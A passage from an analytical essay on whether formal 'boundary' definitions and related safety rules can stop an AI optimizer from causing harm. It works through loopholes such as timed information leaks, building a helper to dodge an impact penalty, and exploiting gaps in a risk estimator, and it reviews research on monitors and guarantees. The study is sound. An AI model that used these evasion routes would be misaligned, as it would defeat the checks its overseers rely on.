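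The study mostly measured potential harm, because the researchers could see only single conversations, not what users did afterwards. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, whose product they studied. But it is clear enough how such harm could occur without crossing a defined boundary. Users asked for the words and read them, so the conversations involved no bodily contact and no infiltration.

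Sharma and colleagues also give an example in which nothing harmful reaches the person. Someone who values a forest is short of time and asks an AI to draft her public comment on a plan to clear it. The draft misrepresents her position, and she submits it. Her beliefs and values are intact, but her one contribution to the decision expresses something she doesn't think. No boundary around her body or mind is crossed, because the failure is in a document outside her.

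### People outside the boundary

A commenter on Chipmonk's essay described how to hurt a man called Steve without piercing his boundary. Bob, who wants to hurt Steve, has an AI create minds that Steve would care about and make them suffer, and nobody tells Steve. Bob knew Steve before anyone built the AI that enforces boundaries, so he doesn't need to extract any information from him. The suffering doesn't affect any prediction about Steve's body or thoughts, so neither infiltration nor prediction error rises.

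A designer can respond by protecting the victims' boundaries too. This closes the route for everyone the rule covers, but the designer must first decide whom to cover, and Bob's AI can create kinds of minds that nobody considered. Other commenters worried about dogs and about people outside the protected group. One of them wanted to add boundaries around families and friendships, with most of the weight on individual humans. Nobody in the discussion offered a formula for the weights.

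The commenter who invented the example agreed that designers could patch it. But he thought the patch probably wouldn't protect Steve from a clever AI that already wanted to hurt him, because the AI could find holes that no human would think of. He compared this to keeping an AI in a box after fixing every flaw humans can find in it. He allowed that boundaries might be useful against less capable adversaries.

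### Harms below the threshold

Any limit on infiltration applies to leaks aggregated over time. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* allows aggregating them by an average, a discounted average or a maximum, and each method leaves room for harm.

For example, over 1,000 steps, one rule could limit the average leak to 0.1 bit a step, and another could limit the largest single leak to 1 bit.

| Rule | Most that can leak in one step | Most that can leak in total |
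|---|---|---|
| Average of at most 0.1 bit a step | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Maximum of 1 bit in any step | 1 bit | 1,000 bits |
| Both | 1 bit | 100 bits |

The average rule allows 0.1 bits per step, or 100 bits over 1,000 steps, and the optimizer can leak them all in one step if it leaks nothing in the other 999. The maximum rule prevents this burst but allows 1 bit in every step, or 1,000 bits in total. Together, the rules limit the total to 100 bits and force the optimizer to spread them over at least 100 steps, which improves on either rule alone. But 100 bits are enough for the optimizer to dictate the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, and a person may face fewer than 100 such questions about her marriage, home and savings.

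Discounted averaging, which gives later steps less weight, is worse. With a discount factor of 0.99, a leak t steps from the start has a weight of 0.01 × 0.99ᵗ. At the last of the 1,000 steps, t is 999 and the weight is about 0.0000004, so a limit of 0.1 bit would allow a leak of more than 200,000 bits at that step. An optimizer that can delay its leak would therefore do so.

Lengthening the period also loosens the average rule, since 10,000 steps allow 1,000 bits. A designer could cap the lifetime total instead, but a limit on bits does not limit the harm. Suppose a hidden device will stop a sleeping woman's heart if a coin lands heads and do nothing if it lands tails. Like the implant that wrote a coin's result into a woman's brain, the device leaks 1 bit, so it satisfies every rule in the table. A harmless machine that set the colour of her dreams to one of 1,024 equally likely shades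 would leak 10 bits and break the maximum rule.

Many small contributions from different sources can also add up to serious harm. A commenter on Chipmonk's essay imagined an AI that adds a small amount of toxic gas to the atmosphere, while a billion like it make the planet uninhabitable. Critch's formula treats the environment as a whole, so in principle it captures the combined effect on a person. A rule for one optimizer has to isolate that optimizer's contribution. If a thousand optimizers each added 0.05 bits a step, every one would comply with a limit of 0.1 bit, but together they would add 50 bits a step if their effects summed. A shared budget would prevent this if someone had the authority to divide it among them.

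### Acting through another agent

When programmers forbid an AI to do something, the prohibition often doesn't cover a machine the AI builds to do it, as Yudkowsky's heroin example showed. Researchers have studied the same loophole in impact measures, which penalize an AI for changing the world too much, whatever its task. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) rewards an AI for completing its task and penalizes it for changing its ability to complete a range of other tasks. If that ability stays about the same, the AI probably hasn't broken much or gained much power. Turner found that the method produced cautious behaviour in small grid worlds and more complex simulated environments, but he does not claim that it reliably prevents power-seeking.

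Suppose a robot on a grid must press a blue button. Its designers measure its other abilities by how soon any robot could press a red button if the first robot did its best to make that happen. Reaching either button in d moves is worth 0.9ᵈ. The robot starts eight moves from the red button, so its ability there is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, and the designers penalize any increase above that.

The short way to the blue button takes nine moves but passes right beside the red one, where the robot's ability to press the red button rises to 0.9 and it incurs a large penalty. The long way takes 28 moves and never goes closer to the red button than the starting point, so the robot incurs no penalty, but its reward is only 0.9²⁸, or 0.05. If the robot can spend five moves building a helper from spare parts, the helper can take the short way and press the blue button on move 14, for a reward of 0.9¹⁴,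 or 0.23. The robot stays where it was, so its own ability to press the red button is still 0.43 and it incurs no penalty.

This works only if the robot cannot give the helper orders. If it could tell the helper to press the red button, its ability to get the button pressed would rise as the helper went past, and the penalty would return. The measure therefore rewards the robot for building a machine and giving up control of it, and a designer worried about powerful AI is unlikely to want this. If the short way ran across the red button itself, the helper would still have to go around, because sending it across would immediately raise the robot's expected score for the red button.

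An optimizer can use a helper to get around some of the four boundary definitions more easily than others. A helper easily gets around rules based on bodily contact or property if they cover only the optimizer's own acts. Infiltration is harder to evade because a designer can measure it at the person and count it regardless of who caused it. Whether a piercing rule catches the harm depends on how far ahead its comparison extends. Building a helper in a workshop doesn't make predictions about a woman across town any worse that day, so a comparison limited to that day would miss the harm. A comparison that followed all later consequences would catch it, as long as the designers could predict what the helper would do.

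Designers might try to make the optimizer responsible for what its helpers do, but they would then have to define a helper. In the grid example, a helper needs no intelligence, since a boulder rolling towards the blue button would work just as well. A helper could also be a person whom the optimizer pays. A rule broad enough to cover both would make the optimizer responsible for almost anything done by anyone who had dealt with it, including what a customer did with a kitchen knife it had sold them.

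### Dependence, and harm with no violator

A commenter on the compilation of boundary research imagined an AI that automates the entire economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machines. People die, but the AI has crossed nobody's boundary. The reply was that an AI that had promised its support would be stealing by breaking that promise. This doesn't cover an optimizer that merely offered a cheaper service month by month, because it would have made no promise.

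How we judge the withdrawal also depends on what we compare it with. People who have lost their farms and skills are much worse off than if the AI had never existed. But they are no worse off than if the AI did nothing from today on, because withdrawing amounts to doing nothing. Dalrymple's treatment of omissions suggests the second comparison, which makes the withdrawal as innocent as the withheld cure.

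In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a similar loss in which nobody withdraws anything or plans any harm. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. A company therefore has to please customers, and a government has to keep taxpayers and soldiers reasonably willing. If AI systems did most of the work, companies and governments would lose this reason to serve people. A firm that kept humans in charge would lose business to firms that didn't.

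AI could make food unaffordable without anyone crossing a defined boundary. Suppose a landowner earns £500 a year from a hectare of wheat, and a company that runs AI systems offers him £900 for the same hectare. He accepts, as do thousands of other landowners, and bread becomes more expensive. People whose wages have fallen because AI does their jobs can no longer buy it. Every lease was voluntary. Nobody touched the hungry or took anything they owned, and they learned of the higher prices by seeing them. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this kind of drift can occur even while every AI system does what its own instructions specify. All four definitions fail to cover this harm because each requires an act that crosses a line around a person, and these people have instead lost the bargaining power that used to get others to supply them.

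Adding a constructive goal could prevent starvation, for example if a state taxed the AI companies and used the money to feed everyone. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this shifts the burden to the state, which would then have economic power over its citizens and would no longer need their taxes. They say citizens could end up like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. Everyone would still have the clean water, sustenance and breathable air on Dalrymple's list.

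*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks (2025)* classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. It places much of the remedy downstream, in how societies integrate AI and meet people's basic needs. On this account, prohibitions on individual acts play only a small role.

Researchers disagree about whether the drift would go that far. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, leave out conflict and collective action, and treat societies as if they would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. He also thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, just as depositors who fear that a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Kulveit and colleagues do consider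 resistance, but argue that strikes, boycotts and protests become less effective as AI replaces workers and soldiers and companies use their growing wealth to influence politics. Neither side has measurements that could settle this. If Jedlička is right, the outcome is less likely, but a boundary rule is no better at preventing it, because the leases would remain permitted until people organized to forbid them.

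## Does adding boundary definitions shrink the gap or move it?

Bodily contact, infiltration, piercing and property rights all leave an optimizer free to withhold a cure or to hurt somebody a person loves. A designer who notices this can write a fifth definition, then a sixth. If the optimizer's options stay the same, each addition can only shrink the gap, because the union rule still forbids everything it forbade before:

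Gₖ₊₁ = Gₖ \ Bₖ₊₁

Gₖ is the gap under k definitions, and Bₖ₊₁ is the set of actions the new definition forbids. A smaller gap isn't always safer, because the optimizer needs only one route through it.

### A counting model

A simple model illustrates how quickly the gap shrinks, though nobody has counted the routes to a real harm or measured how many of them a boundary definition catches. Suppose that N routes lead to the forbidden outcome, and that each definition catches a share q of them independently of the others, so knowing whether one definition catches a route gives no clue about whether another does. One definition then leaves N(1−q) routes on average, and k definitions leave N(1−q)ᵏ.

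If N is 1,000 and q is 0.5, ten definitions leave 1,000/1,024 routes on average, or about one. That is not safe, because the chance that at least one route survives is 1 − (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 62%. It takes 17 definitions to bring that chance below 1%. If N is 1,000,000, ten definitions leave an average of 977 routes, and it takes twenty to reduce the average to about one.

The last two columns of the table relax the assumption of independence.

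| Definitions | 1,000 routes | 1,000,000 routes | 1,000 routes, 20 in a shared blind spot | 1,000 routes, half of them hard to catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500,000 | 510 | 500 |
| 5 | 31 | 31,250 | 51 | 295 |
| 10 | 1 | 977 | 21 | 174 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 1 | 20 | 61 |
| 50 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 20 | 3 |

In the fourth column, 2% of the routes (20 of 1,000) lie in a blind spot shared by all the definitions. Each added definition halves what is left of the other 980, but the 20 remain however many the designer adds.

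In the last column, every route can be caught, but half are harder to catch. Each definition catches 90% of the easy half and 10% of the hard half, so it still catches half of all the routes. The easy routes are soon gone, but each definition removes only a tenth of the remaining hard ones. Ten definitions therefore leave 174 routes instead of one. A designer who measured only the average catch rate would not predict this difference.

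### Count, score and harm

The number of routes left is one measure of the gap. A designer also needs to know how much harm the highest-scoring route does and how high it scores, since the score determines whether the optimizer will use it.

We can estimate the score by ranking the routes from best to worst by the optimizer's objective. If the definitions catch high-ranking and low-ranking routes equally often, each route survives with probability (1−q)ᵏ, and the best surviving route has an average rank of about 1/(1−q)ᵏ. When q is 0.5, that is rank 2 after one definition and rank 32 after five. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the behaviour designers forbid was probably one that the AI's objective rated highly. Real definitions may therefore catch high-ranking routes more often than low-ranking ones.

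Only the harmful routes that outscore the best harmless action affect what the optimizer does, like the three dishonest plans on the travel website.

Harm may not fall when the other two measures do. Suppose a program recovers overdue loans. Its highest-scoring plan is to phone a borrower twenty times a day, which scores 100 and makes her lose some sleep. Its next best is to tell her employer about the debt, which scores 95 and makes her lose her job. If the designer forbids the calls, the gap has one fewer route and the top score drops by five points, but the borrower is worse off.

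### When the gap only moves

An optimizer loses little by moving down the list if scores fall slowly. If each route scores 0.1% less than the one above it, the 32nd route, roughly where five definitions leave the optimizer, still scores 97% as much as the first. If each route scores 10% less, the 32nd scores only 4% as much.

This also changes how many definitions the designer needs. Suppose the best harmless action scores 60% as much as the best harmful route. In the steep list, five harmful routes outscore the harmless action, and seven definitions leave less than a 5% chance that any of them survives. In the shallow list, 511 harmful routes outscore it, so getting the chance below 5% takes fourteen definitions.

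Because the definitions share blind spots, they can push the optimizer only so far down the list. If the 20 routes that no definition of this kind can catch are spread randomly among the 1,000, the best of them ranks about 48th on average. In the shallow list, that route earns 95% of the top score, and adding more definitions of the same kind won't lower that.

Growing capability raises N because a more capable optimizer knows more chemistry, writes better software and plans further ahead. If it can plan one step further and has ten choices at that step, it has ten times as many plans. When q is 0.5, each doubling of N takes one more definition to offset, so a tenfold increase takes three or four. A designer can therefore offset a large growth in options with a modest number of definitions, but only if the new definitions are as good as the old ones and independent of them. When q is 0.1,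 each doubling takes between six and seven more definitions.

Arbital calls a problem *patch-resistant* if most simple fixes only move it elsewhere. The term is a caution against naive fixes and doesn't mean the problem is unsolvable. Arbital predicts that anything designers had to patch until it worked "is probably going to break hard" at a much higher level of capability. It says the danger is greater when designers are under pressure to get today's system running.

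AI researchers eventually solved one patch-resistant problem. Early researchers tried to write logical rules for reasoning about a burglar alarm, which an earthquake can also set off. An alarm suggests a burglar and an earthquake causes an alarm, but an alarm during an earthquake does not suggest a burglar. Researchers had to keep adding special cases, because logic was a poor fit for this kind of reasoning. Causal models, which represent what causes what and how likely it is, later covered all the cases with one compact structure.

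A good definition of a boundary might do the same for harm. An article on Arbital gives a reason for doubt, which is that human values have many independent parts, so getting one part right does nothing to fix the others. In mathematics, by contrast, a system able to prove Fermat's Last Theorem could probably work out Gödel's theorem without further help. If harm is more like values than like mathematics, each definition will cover only its own kind of harm.

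### Do separate efforts miss the same things?

The counting model depends heavily on failures being independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and the nine extra safeguards add nothing.

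Knight and Leveson (1986) tested an assumption of this kind for software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In *N-version programming*, several programmers separately write the same program, every version runs on each input, and the majority answer is used. Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of one program from students at two universities. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set would have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. In terms of the counting model, a version corresponds to a definition, an input to a route, and a wrong output to a route that the definition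 misses.

Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If versions with these failure rates failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), but they did so on 1,255. By the same calculation, three or more would have failed together on fewer than one input, but they did so on 704. On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

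About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Every shared fault they had analysed involved students from both universities. Rather than blaming the specification, Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody, as in the last column of the table, or that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

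Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and his former students objected that a more disciplined process would have removed most of these faults. Nearly five years after first presenting their results, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that nobody had shown this in a controlled experiment. By then, a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which one of the critics had worked on, had reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

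The critics also cited a study of six programs in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that faults don't have to be identical to cause failures on the same input. Many of the joint failures in their own experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs. Likewise, boundary definitions that look nothing alike can miss the same route.

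Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different AI tools did not prevent shared failures. Of the 158 pairs in which the programs came from different tools and both failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

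Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. But the groups that failed averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419. Voting removed nearly every failure except a block that many programs shared. The 20 blind-spot routes behave the same way in the counting model. Most of the faulty programs had trouble with the same two conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them.

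These experiments are limited evidence about boundaries. Both used the same short program, and Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether their result would extend to others. The Shape of Code notes that later studies with human programmers found much lower error rates, and suggests that the 1986 rate was higher because the programmers were students. It also reports a common suspicion that a shared specification leads programmers into the same mistakes, though its author knew of no published study of this.

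Boundary definitions have a shared specification, the idea of a boundary. Prohibitions on infiltration and piercing, for example, both permit most of what reaches a person through her perceptions. Boundary researchers also read and comment on each other's work, whereas the students did not consult each other.

The comparison is also too pessimistic because a majority vote among three programs fails when two of them fail, while the union rule fails only when every definition misses a route. No input made all 27 of the students' programs fail. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway signalling system that works more like the union rule. Two programs run side by side, and the signals turn red if their results differ, so one correct program is enough to stop the trains.

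However, a test of this kind can reveal a fault only if at least one program lacks it. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that they would not have noticed a fault common to all the versions and the reference program, though they thought such a fault very unlikely. Boundary definitions have no reference program, so a harm that all of them miss may be discovered only when somebody suffers it. More testing may not settle whether the definitions fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme levels of reliability that life-critical systems need.

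In a theoretical analysis, Dung and Mai considered whether seven AI alignment techniques might fail under seven conditions, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failure conditions. They recommend that researchers often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it is more likely to fail.

The counting model supports this advice. With ten definitions and a blind spot of 20 routes, about 21 routes remain. An eleventh definition of the same kind removes half a route on average, while one that catches half of the blind spot and nothing else removes ten.

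### The price in useful actions

Each definition also forbids some harmless and useful actions by mistake. If each wrongly forbids 3% of them, independently of the others, 74% remain allowed after ten definitions and 22% after fifty. If all fifty wrongly forbade the same 3%, 97% would remain allowed. Similar definitions therefore wrongly forbid fewer of these actions than varied ones do, but they also leave a larger gap.

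Overblocking can even send the optimizer back into the gap. With both hidden charges forbidden and the insurer paying more, the travel website's optimizer chose the fair offer over the lie. If the website's owner then added a rule against asking customers questions at the checkout, the rule would forbid the fair offer and leave the lie as the best plan.

Adding boundary definitions can lower the chance of harm at first and then raise it. Suppose an optimizer can choose from 1,000 useful harmless actions and 1,000 harmful routes, 20 of which no definition catches, and each is equally likely to score highest. With no definitions, the chance that it chooses a harmful route is 50%. Each definition independently catches half of the other harmful routes and wrongly forbids 3% of the harmless actions. Ten definitions reduce the chance to about 2.8%, but with fifty it is 8.4%, and with a hundred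 it is about 30%. After the first ten, more definitions remove almost no harmful routes but keep removing harmless actions.

The exact turning point depends on invented numbers, but whenever the definitions share a blind spot and each new one overblocks independently, adding enough of them makes a harmful choice more likely.

### Too weak or too broad

In the debate under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, a commenter claimed that no reasonably precise definition of a boundary could both be useful and come close to guaranteeing safety. On this view, every definition is either easy to evade or too broad to be practical, which would make the arithmetic above pointless.

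The commenter's argument considers one definition at a time and assumes that each must be nearly sufficient by itself. Under the union rule, each definition can be weaker because the others can forbid routes it misses. In the counting model, each definition misses half of the harmful routes, but ten together allow only a thousandth of them and still allow 74% of the useful actions, so the ensemble is neither very weak nor very broad. The dilemma defeats the whole ensemble only if the definitions share a blind spot or forbid useful actions almost as readily as harmful ones. Some routes are missed by all four definitions compared earlier, which is evidence of a shared blind spot, so the commenter may be right in practice even though his argument doesn't establish it.

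Another commenter conjectured that somebody could prove a version of the dilemma. He imagined choosing a property of the boundary at random, without reference to what lies inside, and requiring an AI to preserve it. The property would very probably either fail to stop an adversary from damaging the person or be so restrictive that it would itself frustrate what she wants. He called this a counting argument, meaning that it relies on there being far more bad properties than good ones.

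The conjecture seems plausible for properties chosen at random. A random rule is no more likely to forbid harmful actions than useful ones. If it forbids half of each, ten such rules leave about a thousandth of each. But designers don't choose at random, and a definition that forbids half of the harmful actions and 3% of the useful ones is far from random. The commenter reached a similar conclusion, that researchers need to do better than random properties. His condition that the property ignore what lies inside the boundary also excludes Critch's measure, which depends on how the person's inner state evolves.

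A further objection, from the commenter who invented the Steve example, is that a clever AI will find holes that people cannot. In the counting model, the routes that no human can think of form a shared blind spot. If 1% of 100,000 routes are of this kind, 1,000 will remain after people have patched all the others. Patches that respond to known holes catch none of these routes, and hiring more people to look for holes doesn't change that.

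This is a strong argument against patches that name particular acts, but it is weaker against general definitions. A limit on infiltration would forbid even a kind of implant that no human had imagined. How much protection remains depends on whether the AI's unforeseen plans cross a boundary, and Bob's plan to make other minds suffer does not cross one.

The objection also assumes an AI that already wants to hurt Steve. The commenter was worried about an AI built to carry out what humanity as a whole wants. He thought a small group of fanatics could come to dominate such a goal and demand the punishment of people like Steve. His remedy was to give each person meaningful influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts. In terms of the travel website, this would lower the scores of harmful plans, including those nobody had foreseen, instead of forbidding them one at a time.

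## When can the gap be proved closed, and when must one remain?

In the counting model, every definition misses some routes, so no number of definitions makes the gap certainly empty. A definition that misses none closes the gap by itself. If F ⊆ Bⱼ for some j, every harmful action lies in Bⱼ and therefore in the union, so

G = F \ (B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ … ∪ Bₖ) = ∅

Such a definition is easy to write by restating the forbidden end. In the example of the old man's house, it would forbid any action by which he loses the house without knowingly agreeing. The gap is then formally empty, but somebody still has to decide whether a particular letter falls under the definition, which depends on what the old man will believe after reading the letter. The proof is only useful if the system can recognize the actions in Bⱼ, including plans nobody has imagined, without knowing for certain what each plan will cause.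 Two theoretical papers address this uncertainty by forbidding actions that would be harmful under plausible hypotheses about the world.

### Rejecting whatever a plausible theory calls harmful

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of theories that fit the evidence equally well, one of which is correct, though we don't know which. If most of the theories wrongly predict that an action is harmless, a majority vote will go against the correct one. But the highest risk that any theory predicts can't be lower than the risk the correct theory predicts. Rejecting every action whose highest predicted risk exceeds some limit is the union rule, applied to theories instead of boundary definitions.

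Real theories differ in plausibility. A Bayesian system gives each theory a starting probability, called its prior, and revises it as evidence arrives. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by their current probability and keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the total for itself and all higher-ranked theories. Suppose four theories have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. With α = 0.1, the system keeps the top two, because the third theory's share is 8/98, or about 0.08. With α = 0.05, it keeps the third as well. A smaller α keeps more theories and therefore forbids more actions.

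The main result is that if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of any action never exceeds the highest risk predicted for it by any theory the system keeps. For example, if the true theory has a prior of 1% and the designer accepts a 5% chance of failure, α must be below 0.0005. The proof works because evidence produced by the true theory seldom counts heavily against it, so the chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

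If the true theory has a prior of zero, no α is small enough. Bengio and colleagues note that with independent observations, a system without the true theory will settle on the theories closest to it in predicting those observations, but such theories can still be wrong about harm. In their example, harm counts as having occurred under one theory when it actually occurs, and under another when somebody records it. While the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of such data favours the correct one. A system that acted only on the most probable theory might choose wrongly. With a small enough α, the system would probably keep both, and if the correct theory also counts tampering with the records as harmful, the system could avoid even the first instance of tampering.

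Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated gambling game with ten options and up to 25 turns. The system began with 1,024 equally probable theories about the payoffs. A payoff above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game, so seeking high payoffs conflicted with safety. With α close to 1, the rule seldom rejected an action, and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every action, which prevented explosions but earned very little. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a rule that averaged the theories' predictions.

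Each theory had a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee would require α to be below about 0.00005, which is well within the range where the rule forbids nearly everything. At larger values of α, the estimated risk exceeded the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, so the theorem's bound is looser than it needs to be. But most of those overestimates were for fairly safe actions. When α was large, the rule usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true risk was 50%.

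A practical system would also need a trained neural network to estimate the risks, because there are too many theories to check individually. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem whether the agent proposing the actions might learn to find loopholes in that estimator. This would be a nearest unblocked strategy against the guard, which the theorem doesn't exclude because it assumes the probabilities are computed correctly.

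### Harms that nobody has described

Designers could also try to avoid harms that they cannot define. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that considers many models of the world and assigns a probability to each. It selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. The agent lets a mentor, such as a human, choose instead if the mentor seems likely to earn considerably more, or if the worst case is a reward of zero whatever the agent does.

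Let E be any event that has never happened, such as the release of an unknown poison. Cohen and Hutter's proof uses a "doom model" that matches the real world exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Everything the agent has observed fits the doom model and the true model equally well, so the evidence can't rule out the doom model without also ruling out the true one. As long as the agent keeps the doom model, the worst case for any plan that causes E is zero reward, so the agent chooses another plan or asks its mentor.

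The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

where w(μ) is the prior of the true model and c_E is the doom model's prior divided by the true model's. Their product is simply the prior of the doom model. If that is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999999, so the agent must take seriously almost every model it can conceive of. Cohen and Hutter note that a long period of following the mentor beforehand would make the true model much more probable, which would make the requirement easier to meet.

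The theorem assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, that the rewards it receives are always above some positive minimum, that the mentor does not cause E, and that a program could check, within the computing limits set for the models, whether E has occurred. Cohen and Hutter could make the first assumption nearly harmless by giving the agent an enormous class of models, but they acknowledge that nobody could run the resulting agent.

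Even under these assumptions, the guarantee has a gap. The designers don't have to describe E, but they do have to choose β, and the theorem doesn't protect against events whose doom models have a prior below 1 − β. If the agent's priors favour simple models, as is common in this kind of theory, these will be the events that take longest to describe. The guarantee also applies equally to good and bad events, so the same proof shows that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cure a disease.

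A very pessimistic agent probably never does anything that its mentor would never do, but it can do the same things in different proportions. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. The agent comes to choose heads more than half the time, however large β is, and an observer can eventually tell that the choices aren't random. The change is an improvement in this example, but an agent that learned from a mentor who occasionally sent advertisements could send them much more often, causing harm through many small acts that each had a precedent.

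### Can a short list be enough?

Dalrymple's conjecture about features that humans can understand is called the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. "Deontic" means concerned with what is permitted and forbidden. In the terms of the closure proof, the hypothesis is that a list of prohibitions covers F, where F contains only the routes to an existential catastrophe. This is much less ambitious than covering every harm, so the hypothesis could be true even if the bad purchase and the secret suffering of somebody Steve cares about remained in the gap for harm. The hypothesis also requires a way to keep all the features near zero using existing science, so forbidding everything would not be enough, even though that would cover F. Dalrymple is optimistic because of Critch and Garrabrant's progress in formalizing boundaries.

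Leventov, a commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, thinks that no finitely specified set of rules would ensure existential safety. He regards ethics as a style of behaviour that many theories, from neuroscience to evolutionary game theory, can describe in somewhat different ways. None of them fully covers the others, so he doubts that a single rule could capture it. He also argues that crossing a boundary is sometimes right, for example to kill Hitler in 1940. Someone replied that the theory might have to minimize the net number of violations, but worried that this came too close to utilitarianism.

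A finite list can be complete, as the exact definition of checkmate shows. Leventov's argument is stronger against the idea that rules could capture the whole of ethics than against Dalrymple's narrower claim. The Hitler example shows at most that obeying the rules can be wrong, not that it would lead to extinction. Leventov's example of an AI that automates the economy and then stops maintaining it is a stronger objection, because it describes a route to extinction that crosses no boundary. Dalrymple could close that route with a constructive goal requiring a continued supply of food and water. They disagree about whether a short list of such goals would close every other route, and neither has a proof.

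### What one omitted attribute costs

Some theorems show that leaving out a single item can be disastrous. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes that a person cares about. More of any attribute makes her better off, but resources are limited. Each attribute has a minimum. A robot maximizes a *proxy*, an objective that stands in for what she wants but includes only J of the L attributes.

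If the robot's search settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the state would not have been the best one for the proxy. The robot reduces omitted attributes only because doing so frees resources.

For example, suppose an optimizer allocates up to 40 hours of staff time a day in a care home among meals, washing, medicine and company. The residents' welfare is the product of the hours given to each task, so it falls towards zero if any task's hours do. At first, each task gets five hours, and welfare is 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625. The optimizer maximizes the product of the hours for only the tasks the manager has included in its objective, and every task has a guaranteed minimum.

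| Tasks in the objective | Welfare if the minimum is 6 minutes | Welfare if the minimum is 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Meals | 0.04 | 5 |
| Meals and washing | 4 | 95 |
| Meals, washing and medicine | 235 | 1,141 |
| All four | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Each added task helps, but with a minimum of six minutes, the residents are worse off than at the start until the manager has included all four. With a minimum of 30 minutes, three tasks are enough to leave them better off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem shows that optimizing the proxy will eventually push welfare below any given level, however low, if the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough. This is true for every J smaller than L, so including one more attribute doesn't remove the danger unless it is the last one missing.

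The theorem holds exactly when a compactness condition is met. Loosely, this means that any large enough change to the world leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The condition is usually met because each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the last. If the residents' welfare were the sum of the hours instead of the product, 40 hours of meals would be as good as ten hours of each of the four tasks, so leaving out the other three would do no harm.

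The theorem is about objectives, but prohibitions in the care home behave similarly, in that each rule helps but most of the improvement comes from the last one. Suppose the objective includes only meals, the minimum is six minutes, and the manager adds rules against cutting other tasks below their original five hours. Protecting washing raises welfare from 0.04 to 1.7, and protecting medicine as well raises it to 75. Company, the only task left to cut, still falls to six minutes. Protecting company too raises welfare to 3,125.

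This last case corresponds to one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies. If the robot has to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, anything that improves the proxy also improves the person's welfare. They acknowledge that this is difficult in practice because the omitted attributes are probably numerous and unknown.

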